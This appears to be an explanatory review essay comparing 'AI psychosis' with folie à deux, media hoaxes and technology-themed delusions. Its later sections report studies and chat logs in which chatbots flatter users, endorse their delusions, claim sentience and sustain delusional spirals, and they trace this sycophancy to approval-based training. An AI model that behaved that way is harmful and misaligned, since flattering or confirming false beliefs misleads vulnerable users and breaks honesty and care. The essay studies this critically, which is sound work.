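# Folie à deux and media-driven delusions as precedents for AI psychosis

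## What are AI psychosis and folie à deux?

AI psychosis is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or psychosis more broadly that begin or get worse while a person is using a chatbot heavily. The label had reached the general press by 2025, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed it in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. Alexander cited coverage in The New York Times and Psychology Today and some high-profile cases, but knew of no other attempt to study the condition.

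Alexander asks how common AI psychosis is, whether chatbots drive people mad or attract people who were already ill, and how a conversation could cause something that most people think of as a biological disease. The post gives a rough estimate of how common it is from a survey of the blog's readers. Alexander remarks that nobody would believe in chatbot-induced diabetes, so chatbot-induced psychosis might look like the same kind of mistake. The post collects precedents to help answer these questions, and the one with a psychiatric literature is folie à deux, a delusion that two closely associated people share.

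The Merck Manual chapter *Other Schizophrenia Spectrum and Psychotic Disorders* (Keshavan, 2025) defines psychosis as symptoms that indicate a loss of contact with reality, such as delusions, hallucinations, and disorganized thinking and speech. A delusion is a false belief that contrary evidence does not change and that the person's culture does not share. Without the clause about culture, psychiatrists would have to diagnose delusions in followers of any religion they did not believe in. In Alexander's example, someone who thinks that demons are attacking them is delusional unless they come from a culture where many people report the same thing. The rule works well enough for a belief held by one person or by a thousand, but it is less clear how to apply it to a belief shared by two.

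### The original account and its revisions

The French psychiatrist Jules Baillarger reported cases of "communicated" madness in 1860. In 1877 Lasègue and Falret gave the condition its lasting name, folie à deux, which means roughly "madness of two". In their account, as summarized in *Folie a Deux* (Bhutani and Huremovic, 2021), a more active and intelligent person imposes delusions on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusions are somewhat plausible because they draw on common experiences, hopes and fears. Psychiatrists now call the person who first has the delusion the primary and the person who adopts it the secondary. According to *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022), the traditional description also assumes that the secondary was mentally sound beforehand and gives up the delusion quickly once the two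 are apart.

In *Folie à deux*, Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005) describe a case close to this pattern from Kozhikode, India. A 40-year-old woman with paranoid schizophrenia accused her neighbors of poisoning her drinking water and trying to kill her and her son by black magic. She kept her son indoors and cut off contact with the neighbors. About four years into her illness, the son, then around 16, began to share these beliefs.

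Other pairs did not fit so neatly. In 1942 the psychiatrist Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and described four types, which the medical reference work StatPearls sets out:

- **Imposed psychosis** is the form that Lasègue and Falret described. The delusion passes to a person who was not psychotic, and it soon disappears in that person after separation.
- **Communicated psychosis** also starts in one person, but the other resists for a long time before accepting the delusion, and then keeps it even after separation.
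- **Simultaneous psychosis** appears in both people at once, and both have risk factors of their own.
- **Induced psychosis** occurs when a person who is already psychotic takes on new delusions from another psychotic person.

Bhutani and Huremovic think these distinctions have little clinical significance today. They still help in judging claims about a cure, since separation ends the delusion in the imposed type but, by definition, not in the communicated type.

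The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, listed folie à deux as shared paranoid disorder in its third edition and as shared psychotic disorder in its fourth. DSM-5 dropped the separate diagnosis. Clinicians now record such cases under the broader category of "other specified" psychotic disorders, which is for people whose psychotic symptoms impair them but do not meet the full criteria for any specific disorder. The tenth edition of the World Health Organization's classification, ICD-10, lists the condition as induced delusional disorder.

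### What the published cases contain

Nearly everything known about folie à deux comes from reports of single cases, and two reviews have pooled them. Silveira and Seeman (1995), in *Shared psychotic disorder*, analyzed 61 pairs from reports from 1942 to 1993 that met the DSM-IV criteria. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, extended the work to 2005. They searched several databases for reports in any language and found 64 cases. They kept the 42 that had only one secondary, a clear distinction between primary and secondary, and details such as diagnosis, family history and the nature of the relationship.

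Arnone and colleagues report the counts from both reviews. Several of their percentages do not match the counts (for example, they give six pairs out of 42 as 7.1% instead of 14.3%), so the percentages below are recalculated.

| | 1942–1993 (61 pairs) | 1993–2005 (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Married or common-law couples | 18 (30%) | 22 (52%) |
| Parent and child | 19 (31%) | 8 (19%) |
| Siblings | 18 (30%) | 11 (26%) |
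| Friends | 6 (10%) | 1 (2%) |
| Socially isolated pairs | 53 (87%), disputed | 27 (64%) |
| Psychiatric illness in the secondary's family | 33 (54%) | 12 (29%) |
| Another diagnosis in the secondary | 48 (79%), doubtful | 12 (29%) |
| Hallucinations recorded in the secondary | 19 (31%), with 39 unclear | 25 (60%) |

Family members make up 90% of the earlier pairs and 98% of the later ones, which could reflect shared genes as easily as shared conversation. But 23 of the 42 later pairs were couples or friends, who normally have no blood tie, so shared genes cannot explain most of them. Genes may still explain some cases. Reif and Pfuhlmann (2004), in *Folie a deux versus genetically driven delusional disorder*, examined a pair of identical twins and a mother and daughter who all met the criteria for folie à deux. Under a more detailed diagnostic system, all four had the same psychotic illness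 in their own right. Five of the eleven sibling pairs in the later review were twins.

About two-thirds of pairs were socially isolated in each period, at least as far as the reports mention it. For the earlier period, this relies on the 67.3% that Silveira and Seeman give in the abstract of their review. Arnone and colleagues list that review's figure as 53 pairs, or 84%, but 53 out of 61 is 87%, so Silveira and Seeman's own figure is safer.

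The figures on other illness in secondaries are less reliable. For the earlier period, Arnone and colleagues count 54 secondaries with "pure" shared delusional disorder and 48 with some further condition. These categories can't overlap, yet they total 102 in a group of 61. That leaves Silveira and Seeman's statement that dementia, depression and intellectual disability were common. The later counts are consistent. Thirty secondaries had only the shared disorder, and 12 had another diagnosis: schizophrenia in six, depression in three, bipolar disorder in two and cognitive impairment in one.

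From this Arnone and colleagues argue that secondaries resemble primaries in their susceptibility to mental illness, and that living with the primary may only trigger an illness that would have developed anyway. Six secondaries with schizophrenia are good evidence that this happens. The evidence that secondaries are similarly susceptible is weaker. The review found no statistically significant difference in past psychiatric history, but ten primaries had one, compared with five secondaries, and a sample of 42 pairs is too small to distinguish a twofold difference from none. An earlier review, *Induced psychotic disorder* (Mentjox, van Houten and Kooiman, 1993), covered cases published since 1974 and found no further sign of a hereditary predisposition in the secondary.

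### How rare it is

Folie à deux is repeatedly said to account for 1.7 to 2.6% of psychiatric hospital admissions. Schopfer and Eshmawey call this figure an incidence, apparently relying on StatPearls, which cites a 2003 article by Wehmeier, Barth and Remschmidt. Judging by its title, that article reviews the concept and describes an unusual case involving a whole family. That does not sound like a count of admissions, so the original data probably come from an earlier source. Neither StatPearls nor Schopfer and Eshmawey specify which hospitals or years the figure covers, or what counted as a case.

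Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a set time, and even a well-documented share of admissions would not measure it. If a hospital has 1,000 psychiatric admissions a year and 17 to 26 of them involve folie à deux, the share is 1.7% to 2.6% however many people the hospital serves. The rate would be 17 to 26 admissions per 100,000 people a year if it serves 100,000 people, but 3.4 to 5.2 if it serves 500,000. The share would also change if the hospital closed half its beds and admitted only the most dangerous patients. Admission figures also count a person again each time they return, and they leave out secondaries who stay at home.

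The figure is also hard to reconcile with the published record. This imaginary hospital would see 64 cases within four years, as many as Arnone and colleagues found in twelve years of literature. Either the percentage is too high for ordinary hospitals, or doctors write up a tiny fraction of the cases they see, or both. Other specialists decline to give a number. Keshavan says the prevalence is unknown but the disorder appears to be rare, and Lew-Starowicz (2012), in *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions*, notes that case reports cannot supply definite rates.

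It cannot supply a representative sample either, because many pairs function well enough that nobody sends them to a psychiatrist. Bhutani and Huremovic found their pair by accident. A 47-year-old woman in hospital for gastroenteritis demanded an FBI escort home, and an older woman in her room, who looked like another patient, insisted that the room was bugged and turned out to be her mother. Both went home without a full evaluation of the mother. The psychiatrists could not decide which of the two had influenced the other, so the case would not have met the inclusion criteria of the 2006 review. Mentjox and colleagues report the same difficulty in other families, where the roles sometimes reverse. A pooled sample limited to cases with a clear primary will make the condition look more one-directional than it is.

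The reports also leave out people who live with a deluded person and do not become deluded. Suresh Kumar and colleagues point out that many people with schizophrenia live in close contact with relatives, and that hardly any of those relatives come to share their delusions. Close contact is therefore far from enough. A secondary may also need to be isolated, dependent or ill themselves, but this is difficult to learn from reports that include only the people who became deluded.

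### Whether separation cures the secondary

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that in the typical case, it is usually true that "removing the second person from the first is sufficient for a cure". Keshavan likewise says that the second person typically does not maintain the belief when apart from the first. This standard view matters for the comparison with chatbots because a delusion that ends when the contact ends looks more like the effect of a bad influence than like a disease.

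The case reviews neither confirm nor refute it. Only the 2006 review has figures on treatment. Of its 42 secondaries, eight had separation only, 13 had separation with medication, and 26 had what the table calls medication alone. Those groups add up to 47, so they must overlap. "Alone" probably means one kind of drug, since a separate row lists two secondaries who took drugs in combination. On that reading, 28 secondaries took medication, 13 of whom were also separated from the primary, and half of all secondaries were separated, with or without medication.

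Arnone and colleagues conclude that the belief that separation is the only treatment needed has no support. But they counted which treatments doctors gave, not how many patients recovered. A psychiatrist who has just admitted a frightened and malnourished patient is unlikely to withhold drugs for a month to see what separation does. Medication could therefore be widely used whether separation works in most cases or in few.

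Few studies compare how patients fare under different treatments. *Shared psychotic disorder in children and young people* (Vigo, Ilzarbe and colleagues, 2019) reviewed reports from 1980 to 2017 covering 48 patients under 18, of whom 42 were secondaries. Of the 45 children with usable data, doctors initially separated 18 from the adults involved, and those children did no better or worse than the ones who stayed. According to StatPearls, children should in theory gain the most from separation. But the result is far from decisive, because the children weren't assigned at random and the most severe cases may have been the most likely to be separated. For patients of all ages, *‘Come share my world’ of ‘madness’* (Menculini, Moretti and Tortorella, 2020) screened 834 records, judged nine papers eligible, and describes the outcomes of different treatments as conflicting.

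Individual cases show how the standard view can fail. The psychiatrists in Kozhikode put mother and son in separate closed wards and gave the son no drugs, to find out whether his psychosis was imposed or simultaneous. He deteriorated, so after nearly a week they started antipsychotics, and he recovered fully within a month. A week is a short trial, and being locked in a ward away from his mother may itself have made him worse. In Geneva, Schopfer and Eshmawey treated a mother and daughter who had spent ten years in near-total seclusion, until an electrician saw the state of their apartment and called an ambulance. With separate wards and medication, the mother, who was the primary, lost her delusions of persecution within weeks. The daughter improved only partly, and she reinforced the delusions when she visited her mother, so the staff restricted the visits.

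Alexander's "usually" therefore goes further than the evidence. Separation is a sensible part of treatment and very likely enough for some secondaries, but nobody has measured how many. The standard view also involves circular reasoning, because StatPearls advises clinicians to consider another diagnosis if the delusions persist after separation. If clinicians follow that advice, secondaries who don't recover are no longer counted as having folie à deux, and the cure rate among the rest looks excellent.

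### Whether secondaries have other psychotic symptoms

Alexander also expects secondaries to hold their delusions "in a sort of cognitively normal way", much as people pick up facts or honest mistakes from those around them. He therefore predicts that they will be less likely than other psychotic patients to have hallucinations, disturbed sleep or disorganized speech, or to produce new delusions, though he allows for exceptions.

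The prediction about new delusions fits the evidence well. In both reviews, nearly all secondaries had the same delusions as their primaries, usually of persecution. This is again partly a result of the definition, since a pair with different delusions would not count as folie à deux.

Silveira and Seeman found hallucinations common. In the 2006 review's later cases, 25 of the 42 secondaries had hallucinations: 13 had the same kind as the primary in a weaker form, 11 matched the primary, and one hallucinated when the primary did not. Since 24 primaries also hallucinated, the two groups differed in intensity but hardly in frequency. Vigo and colleagues' figures are more favorable to Alexander. Among the children they report on, 27% of secondaries and 50% of primaries had hallucinations, but there were only six primaries.

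The reviews give no counts for changes in sleep or speech, and the individual cases are mixed. The son in Kozhikode slept little and talked incessantly in the weeks before admission. He had no hallucinations, though his mother heard voices. The daughter in Geneva spoke incoherently and showed thought blocking, in which a train of thought suddenly stops. Her doctors diagnosed severe depression with psychotic symptoms.

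The later counts make it unlikely that all the secondaries who hallucinated already had an illness of their own. Only twelve secondaries had another diagnosis, so even if all twelve hallucinated, at least 13 of the 25 who did had no diagnosis except the shared disorder. Either their doctors missed another illness, as Reif and Pfuhlmann's four patients suggest can happen, or living for years with a psychotic person and few others can produce more than a borrowed belief. If the second explanation is right, the comparison with diabetes fails, and secondaries are not simply healthy people who have been misinformed.

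## Did earlier media make people delusional?

Besides folie à deux, Alexander discusses two strange beliefs that spread through mass media, one from a Soviet television hoax and one from the QAnon conspiracy theory. Neither led to a new psychiatric diagnosis, so they mainly help explain how people without a mental illness can come to believe absurd things. Psychiatrists have separate records, going back to 1810, of patients with delusions about machines and media.

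### The Lenin hoax

On 17 May 1991, Leningrad television broadcast an episode of the popular program The Fifth Wheel in which the musician Sergey Kuryokhin argued that Lenin had been a mushroom. Yurchak (2011), in *A Parasite from Outer Space*, reconstructs the broadcast from a recording. The host, Sergei Sholokhov, introduced Kuryokhin, whom few viewers knew, as a famous political figure and film actor. Sitting in a book-lined office, Kuryokhin claimed that the Bolshevik leaders had eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms for years, and that the mushrooms had gradually displaced their personalities and turned Lenin into a mushroom.

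Much of the evidence was genuine but had nothing to do with the claim. Kuryokhin showed real footage of Lenin and said a boy was always at his side because the boy knew where the best mushrooms grew. The clips showed different groups of people, and the last had no boy in it, but they went by too fast for viewers to check. A real mycologist, who didn't know what Kuryokhin was going to claim, confirmed that some mushrooms have narcotic effects. Yurchak thinks people would have spotted the hoax more easily in print, where they could look again.

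Alexander believes that the program fooled a large part of the Russian population, and quotes a Wikipedia passage with an estimate of 11.3 million "audience members". The passage reads as if all of them believed the interview, but the number is much more likely to be an estimate of how many people watched. Yurchak describes an audience of several million and doesn't say how many believed it. Finding that out would have required a survey of viewers, and neither Yurchak nor the Wikipedia passage mentions one.

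According to Yurchak, some viewers were completely confused, some recognized the irony but were stunned to see it aimed at Lenin on television, and some took the program seriously. Callers overwhelmed the studio afterwards, some protesting and some laughing. Yurchak concludes that most people didn't recognize the program as a hoax, but this doesn't mean they believed Lenin was a mushroom.

The best stories about gullible viewers come from Sholokhov. In one, a delegation of Bolshevik veterans asked a party official whether the claim was true, and she told them it couldn't be, "because a mammal cannot be a plant". Yurchak finds these stories suspiciously self-serving, because Sholokhov looks more enlightened the more people he fooled.

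Alexander draws two lessons from the hoax. The first is that many people lack a "world model", an understanding of how things work that would let them see for themselves why a claim is impossible. They reject the idea that Lenin was a mushroom because it feels absurd and other people would laugh at them for saying it, so they have less reason to reject it when a respectable program presents it as serious. The second is that people take a while to notice when a source that should be official starts to behave unofficially. Alexander suspects that some people see AI as an official source. A drinking companion who calls you a genius is probably joking, but the same compliment is harder to dismiss when it comes from a supposedly rational machine built by a company worth $300 billion.

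Yurchak's account supports the lesson about official sources. Soviet audiences trusted serious television, especially programs on science and culture, and trusted it even more during the reforms of the late 1980s. The lesson about world models is more doubtful. Yurchak argues that the claim was more believable because it was about Lenin, whom nobody joked about on Soviet television. Viewers who reasoned this way did have a model of how Soviet television worked, and it had been accurate until recently.

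However, the hoax is a poor precedent for psychosis. A delusion persists despite contrary evidence, so a viewer who stops believing a program once someone explains the joke was mistaken rather than delusional. The hoax helps explain why a person might accept a false idea from a chatbot, but not why they would keep believing it when everyone else tells them it is false.

### QAnon and the exemption for shared beliefs

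QAnon believers hold on to their ideas. In the most common version, liberal elites molest children to extract an immortality serum from their blood, and Donald Trump is secretly fighting them. The theory spread through sites such as 4chan and Facebook, so Alexander asks why nobody diagnosed its followers with "social media psychosis". One reason is that people already had the category of conspiracy theory, which seemed to fit better. The other is that psychiatrists don't count beliefs shared by a person's culture as delusions, and in practice they extend this exemption to any widely held idea.

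Alexander thinks the exemption is partly self-protection, because no psychiatrist wants to be known for committing people to hospital over their religion. But it also reflects how people in a large group can repeat a strange idea to each other until it seems normal, without anyone being ill.

If social media makes a thousand people believe the same crazy thing, they don't count as psychotic, but they do if chatbots make each of them believe a different crazy thing. Alexander asks whether this is a meaningful difference or "an accounting convention", and leaves the question open.

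The best argument that the difference is real is that the number of people who hold a belief is evidence of how each of them came to hold it. People can pick up QAnon from relatives and websites, the same way they pick up true beliefs. But if a man is alone in thinking that his neighbors can hear his thoughts, he didn't learn it from anyone, and everyone he has asked has probably told him he is wrong. Something about his own mind must have produced the belief and sustained it despite the disagreement. Psychiatrists want to find out what that is, because it may cause other symptoms and may respond to treatment.

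However, if a million strangers adopt a conspiracy theory, the first person to believe it no longer has a belief that counts as a delusion, even though that person's reasons and state of mind haven't changed. Psychiatrists are also inconsistent about whether a belief's origin matters, since they diagnose the secondary in folie à deux, who learned the belief from someone else.

Some followers of a shared theory are themselves mentally unwell. In *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 sources on delusions about technology. They cite research in which people more prone to delusions were also more likely to endorse COVID-19 conspiracy theories and more resistant to changing their minds. The same belief, for instance that vaccines contain microchips, can be an ordinary conviction in one person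 and a delusion in another. They therefore advise clinicians to ask how firmly a person holds the belief, how much of their life it takes up, whether it stops them from functioning, and whether they have other signs of psychosis.

This seems the right answer to the puzzle. The number of people who share a belief is useful evidence about whether a believer is ill, but a poor definition of illness. It is also weaker evidence once chatbots are involved. A belief that nobody else held used to suggest that nobody had encouraged it, but a chatbot can encourage each of a thousand users in a different belief. Some of those users may be ill and others may simply have trusted a bad source, and a clinician would have to examine each one to find out. Alexander doesn't really treat every unusual belief as psychotic either, and elsewhere in the post declines to call people psychotic for having eccentric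 private theories.

### Delusions about technology since 1810

In 1810 John Haslam of London's Bethlem Hospital gave one of the earliest detailed accounts of a technology-themed delusion. He described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk wrote about patients who blamed an "influencing machine" for their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations. Bokhari and colleagues write that these machines incorporated the most advanced technology of the time, but that how they worked remained mysterious.

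Later researchers looked for trends in hospital records. Škodlar and colleagues (2008) studied the records of 120 patients with schizophrenia in Ljubljana, Slovenia, from 1881 to 2000. Delusions of outside influence and control became significantly more common after people there got radio and television. The sample averages one patient a year, which is enough to show a broad trend but too few to date it precisely. Cannon and Kramer (2012) found a similar pattern in American records from 1913 to 1999, where a growing share of delusions involved radio, television, telephones and radar.

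The content of a delusion can also come from a particular film. Gold and Gold (2012) described five patients who were convinced that someone was continuously filming and broadcasting their lives. All five referred to *The Truman Show*, the 1998 film about a man who doesn't know he is the star of a television program. Gold and Gold saw this "Truman Show delusion" as a culturally shaped variant of familiar delusions, such as persecution and grandeur.

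The largest recent study, *'The algorithm is hacked'* (Burns, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), covers 228 adults with psychosis who attended an outpatient program at the University of California, Los Angeles, between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 (52%) had delusions involving technology, such as hacked phones, coded messages online or thoughts sent by text message. Sometimes a trivial event, such as a router resetting or an app changing its logo, set off the fear.

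The odds that a patient had such a delusion rose by about 15% with each later year of admission. Over eight years, that would triple the odds, enough to raise the share of patients with such a delusion from a third to about 60%. The trend is quite uncertain, though, because the 95% confidence interval for the yearly increase runs from 1% to 31%.

All these studies sample people who are already ill, so they can show that the content of delusions changes, but not that more people become deluded. Suppose researchers pick 100 deluded patients from 1920 and 100 from 1960, and find that five in the first group and 40 in the second blame a machine. Perhaps people who would once have blamed the devil blamed the radio instead, and delusions were no more common. Or perhaps radio and television made thousands more people delusional. The samples would look the same either way, because the researchers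 chose how many patients to include. To tell the difference, they would need to compare the incidence of psychosis in the whole population before and after a technology arrived, or between regions that got it at different times.

Psychiatrists call an influence pathoplastic if it shapes the content of an illness without causing it, and most of those who write about technology-themed delusions see technology's role this way. One good reason is that many of the patients hardly used the technology. In *Ever-present threats from information technology*, Mason and colleagues (2014) note that almost all reported cases involve people who were relatively unfamiliar with technology and the internet. Bokhari and colleagues mention some who had no experience of the internet or computers. Using the internet can't have caused those patients' delusions. They must have picked up the theme from what other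 people said about the internet.

Still, Bokhari and colleagues warn that the pathoplastic interpretation is hard to refute, because any new device that appears in a delusion seems to confirm it. Technology may also do more than update the details of old delusions. Hirjak and Fuchs (2010), who analyzed three cases, suggest that modern devices suit psychotic experience especially well because their workings are hidden and they act at a distance. That might explain why delusions of control as a whole became more common in Ljubljana, though this finding too concerns which delusions patients have, not how many people fall ill.

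A few reports come closer to suggesting that media caused psychosis. Nitzan and colleagues (2011) described three people in Israel with no psychiatric history who developed psychosis in connection with the internet. They were inexperienced with technology, were lonely or had suffered a recent loss, and had formed intense relationships with strangers online. But anyone having a first episode of psychosis was free of it before, so the lack of a history doesn't show that the internet was responsible. Yang and Crespi (2025), in *I tweet, therefore I am*, found 13 papers on social media and psychosis that met their criteria. All 13 reported individual cases, which can't establish whether the patient would have stayed well without the internet.

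### Whether AI psychosis is new

Carlbring and Andersson (2025) argue in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that AI psychosis is a modern form of a familiar illness and needs no new diagnosis. Patients have long believed that radio, television or websites were sending them personal messages, so it would be surprising if chatbots did not appear in delusions too.

But Carlbring and Andersson also point out that "Books and films do not converse." They worry about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, because a therapist is supposed to support patients without endorsing their delusions. They conclude that interactivity may change the risk even if the illness is old. This position is more modest than their title suggests and fairly close to that of their critics.

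Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, suggest that chatbots differ from the machines in older delusions because they reply, mirror the user's feelings and reinforce the user's themes. Hudon and Stip present this as a hypothesis to test and do not claim that chatbots cause psychosis.

The difference matters because a chatbot really does address its user personally, and it may tell him that he is brilliant. Matthews's air loom did not exist, and a newsreader who seems to be speaking to one viewer is speaking to everyone. Hudon and Stip mention a 47-year-old Canadian who became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory after ChatGPT repeatedly endorsed his ideas. Unlike someone who hears such praise in a news broadcast, he understood the messages correctly, but he was wrong to believe them. In that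 respect he resembles Kuryokhin's viewers more than he resembles Matthews, except that he kept his belief when other evidence contradicted it.

Flathers and colleagues, as summarized by Bokhari and colleagues, distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. It can be the object of a delusion, as when a patient believes that an AI is directing their life, an amplifier that worsens existing symptoms, a co-author that helps develop a harmful story, or a catalyst that sets off psychosis in someone who was well. The historical studies mostly concern technology as an object, and for that role Carlbring and Andersson are right that chatbots continue an old pattern. The studies offer little guidance on the other three roles, because air looms were imaginary and broadcasts don't adapt to what a patient believes.

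People who say that a chatbot drove someone mad usually mean that it acted as a catalyst. A researcher who helped devise the typology, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), says that this could certainly happen but is very hard to prove, especially from media reports. The same problem affects Nitzan's three patients, who are probably the closest precedent in the psychiatric record. These patients did get replies through their medium, because there were people at the other end.

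## Does talking to a chatbot work like folie à deux?

Alexander's explanation in Astral Codex Ten starts with an introvert who socializes mostly with a chatbot. The person mentions an odd idea, and the chatbot repeats it in a slightly stronger form. Encouraged, the person states it more confidently, and the idea keeps "ricocheting back and forth" until both seem convinced. Among other people, somebody would have objected, or at least nodded politely and ended the conversation.

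This could explain how an odd idea grows, but not where it comes from or why it would make anyone ill. Alexander suggests an answer to each of these questions.

### Crackpots, lost sleep and four groups of patients

One of Alexander's relatives thinks that the theory of evolution cannot work as usually understood, and has developed an alternative that borrows from quantum mechanics. He is happily married, has retired after running a successful business, and doesn't mention the theory unless someone else brings it up. Alexander thinks there must be millions of people like him. He meets many of them while judging grant applications, a few of which propose perpetual motion machines. The relative recently returned to his theory after several years away, apparently with a chatbot's help. The chatbot only made the theory easier to research and write about, but a stranger might conclude that it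 had given him the idea.

As for illness, Alexander compares delusions with mania, the state of extreme energy and excitement that occurs in bipolar disorder. Manic people sleep very little, but lack of sleep can also bring on mania in people who are prone to it. Most people are more tired after a bad night, but a few feel less tired, sleep even less the next night, and spiral into mania. Delusions might reinforce themselves in a similar way. Someone who comes to believe they are the Messiah might be too excited to sleep, and the lack of sleep would muddle their thinking and make them more deluded. If so, the chatbot only has to start the process. This also partly answers the comparison with diabetes, because a conversation can easily keep someone up all night.

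Alexander ends up with four groups of patients:

- people who were already psychotic, and whom the chatbot helps to be psychotic "more effectively"
- people with a mild tendency to crackpot ideas, which the chatbot strengthens until others notice
- people with a weak understanding of how the world works and perhaps a very slight tendency of this kind, which would never have surfaced if they hadn't swapped their usual company for a chatbot that repeated their weirdest ideas
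- a small number of people who at first became only a little more eccentric, but whom this tipped into a full manic episode

Only the third group closely resembles the secondary in folie à deux, a fairly healthy person drawn into a delusion by a companion. This group may be uncommon among psychiatric patients. In Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of 28 patients and triggered new ones in three. But people who merely become strange may never see a psychiatrist.

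### Why a chatbot would agree

In *Technological folie à deux* (2026; preprint 2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues give a more technical account of the same loop, which they call bidirectional belief amplification.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, called sycophancy, begins in training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers ask people to score samples of its responses, then adjust the model to produce more of what scored well. People tend to like information that supports what they already believe, so a response that agrees with them often gets a good score whether or not they are right. The developers wanted responses that were accurate and good for the user, but they trained the model on approval, which is easier to measure. Users may then make this worse by choosing the chatbots that agree with them most.

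The second part is the conversation history. A chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, sometimes together with stored notes about the user. Suppose a man writes that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the chatbot sympathizes. The chatbot then bases its next reply on both messages, without any account from his colleagues. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be especially vulnerable, since they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

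To test the idea, they ran 300 conversations of ten turns each between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia and the other played the chatbot. The user opened each conversation by saying their team hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. Another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message. The effect of the chatbot on the user was 0.374, and the effect of the user on the chatbot was 0.450.

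Each side influenced the other, but these two effects are too weak to produce a spiral by themselves. If the user's paranoia rises by one point, the chatbot's rises by 0.45, which in turn raises the user's by about 0.17 (0.45 × 0.374). The effect would fade within a few exchanges. For paranoia to keep growing, something else has to sustain it, such as each side's tendency to keep writing messages like its own earlier ones.

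The simulation also can't show what happens to people, because no human took part. The copy that played the user had the same training as the copy that played the chatbot, and may have given in where a person would have argued. A paranoid person might have become suspicious of the chatbot. The researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, which ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. They chose these to imitate how a chatbot might behave after a long conversation, but whether a chatbot would come to behave that way without instructions still needs testing.

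GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares six models in test conversations with a deluded and increasingly distressed user. Fewer than 5% of turns from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above zero for confirming the delusion, compared with 41% for the open model Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. Chatbots therefore do not inevitably encourage delusions, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

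In theory, even a perfectly rational user can get caught in this loop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who weighs evidence perfectly but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. She starts out undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she states one of them, more often the one she finds more likely, and a sycophantic chatbot replies with whatever evidence best supports what she just said, inventing it if necessary. With the numbers chosen for the model, one such reply raises her confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to state it again and get more support for it. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has received twelve more replies supporting it than opposing it.

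When the chatbot always replied this way, half of the simulated users reached that point within 100 rounds. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the risk but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Alexander's view that a poor understanding of the world makes people vulnerable, because the simulated user starts with no opinion and hears only from the chatbot. If she began 99% sure of the truth, she would rarely voice the false claim, and she would need 23 extra replies instead of 12. Knowledge still protects her, and talking to someone else presumably would too.

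### What real conversations contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on actual users. The researchers collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to them or their families. Many of these people came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. The study can therefore describe what such conversations look like, but not how common they are or how they differ from those of heavy users who stay well.

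An AI model labeled the messages, and in a sample it matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Moore and colleagues put the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. Both figures are less damning than they sound because they include messages that only summarize what the user said, as a good listener might. The 37.5% of chatbot messages that attached grand significance to the user or the conversation are more worrying.

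In the logs, the chatbots also followed the users' lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. In an interview for Dupré (2026), *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Moore said that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 people in nearly the same dataset to study who influenced whom. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes further ones more likely for a while, and they estimated from the data how quickly this effect fades. A version in which chatbots influenced users fit the logs far better than one in which chatbots only echoed users.

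A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer, and on average it raised the odds of a delusional user message by a little under half. The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, it roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion.

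If this is right, the user starts the delusion and the chatbot then sustains it, largely by staying consistent with what it has already written. Alexander's image of an idea bouncing back and forth would need correcting. The chatbot's consistency could also be what was missing from the simulated conversations about lunch, where the echo alone was too weak.

Still, Mehta and colleagues point out that one thing can predict another without causing it. If a user is becoming manic overnight, their messages will get stranger every hour, and the chatbot's replies will predict those messages even if the replies have no effect. The labels may also be a problem, because the AI model that labeled each message saw the three messages before it. A delusional message may have made the model more likely to label the next one delusional, which would exaggerate how much messages influence the ones soon after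 them. An experiment would settle the matter, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

### Two patients with transcripts

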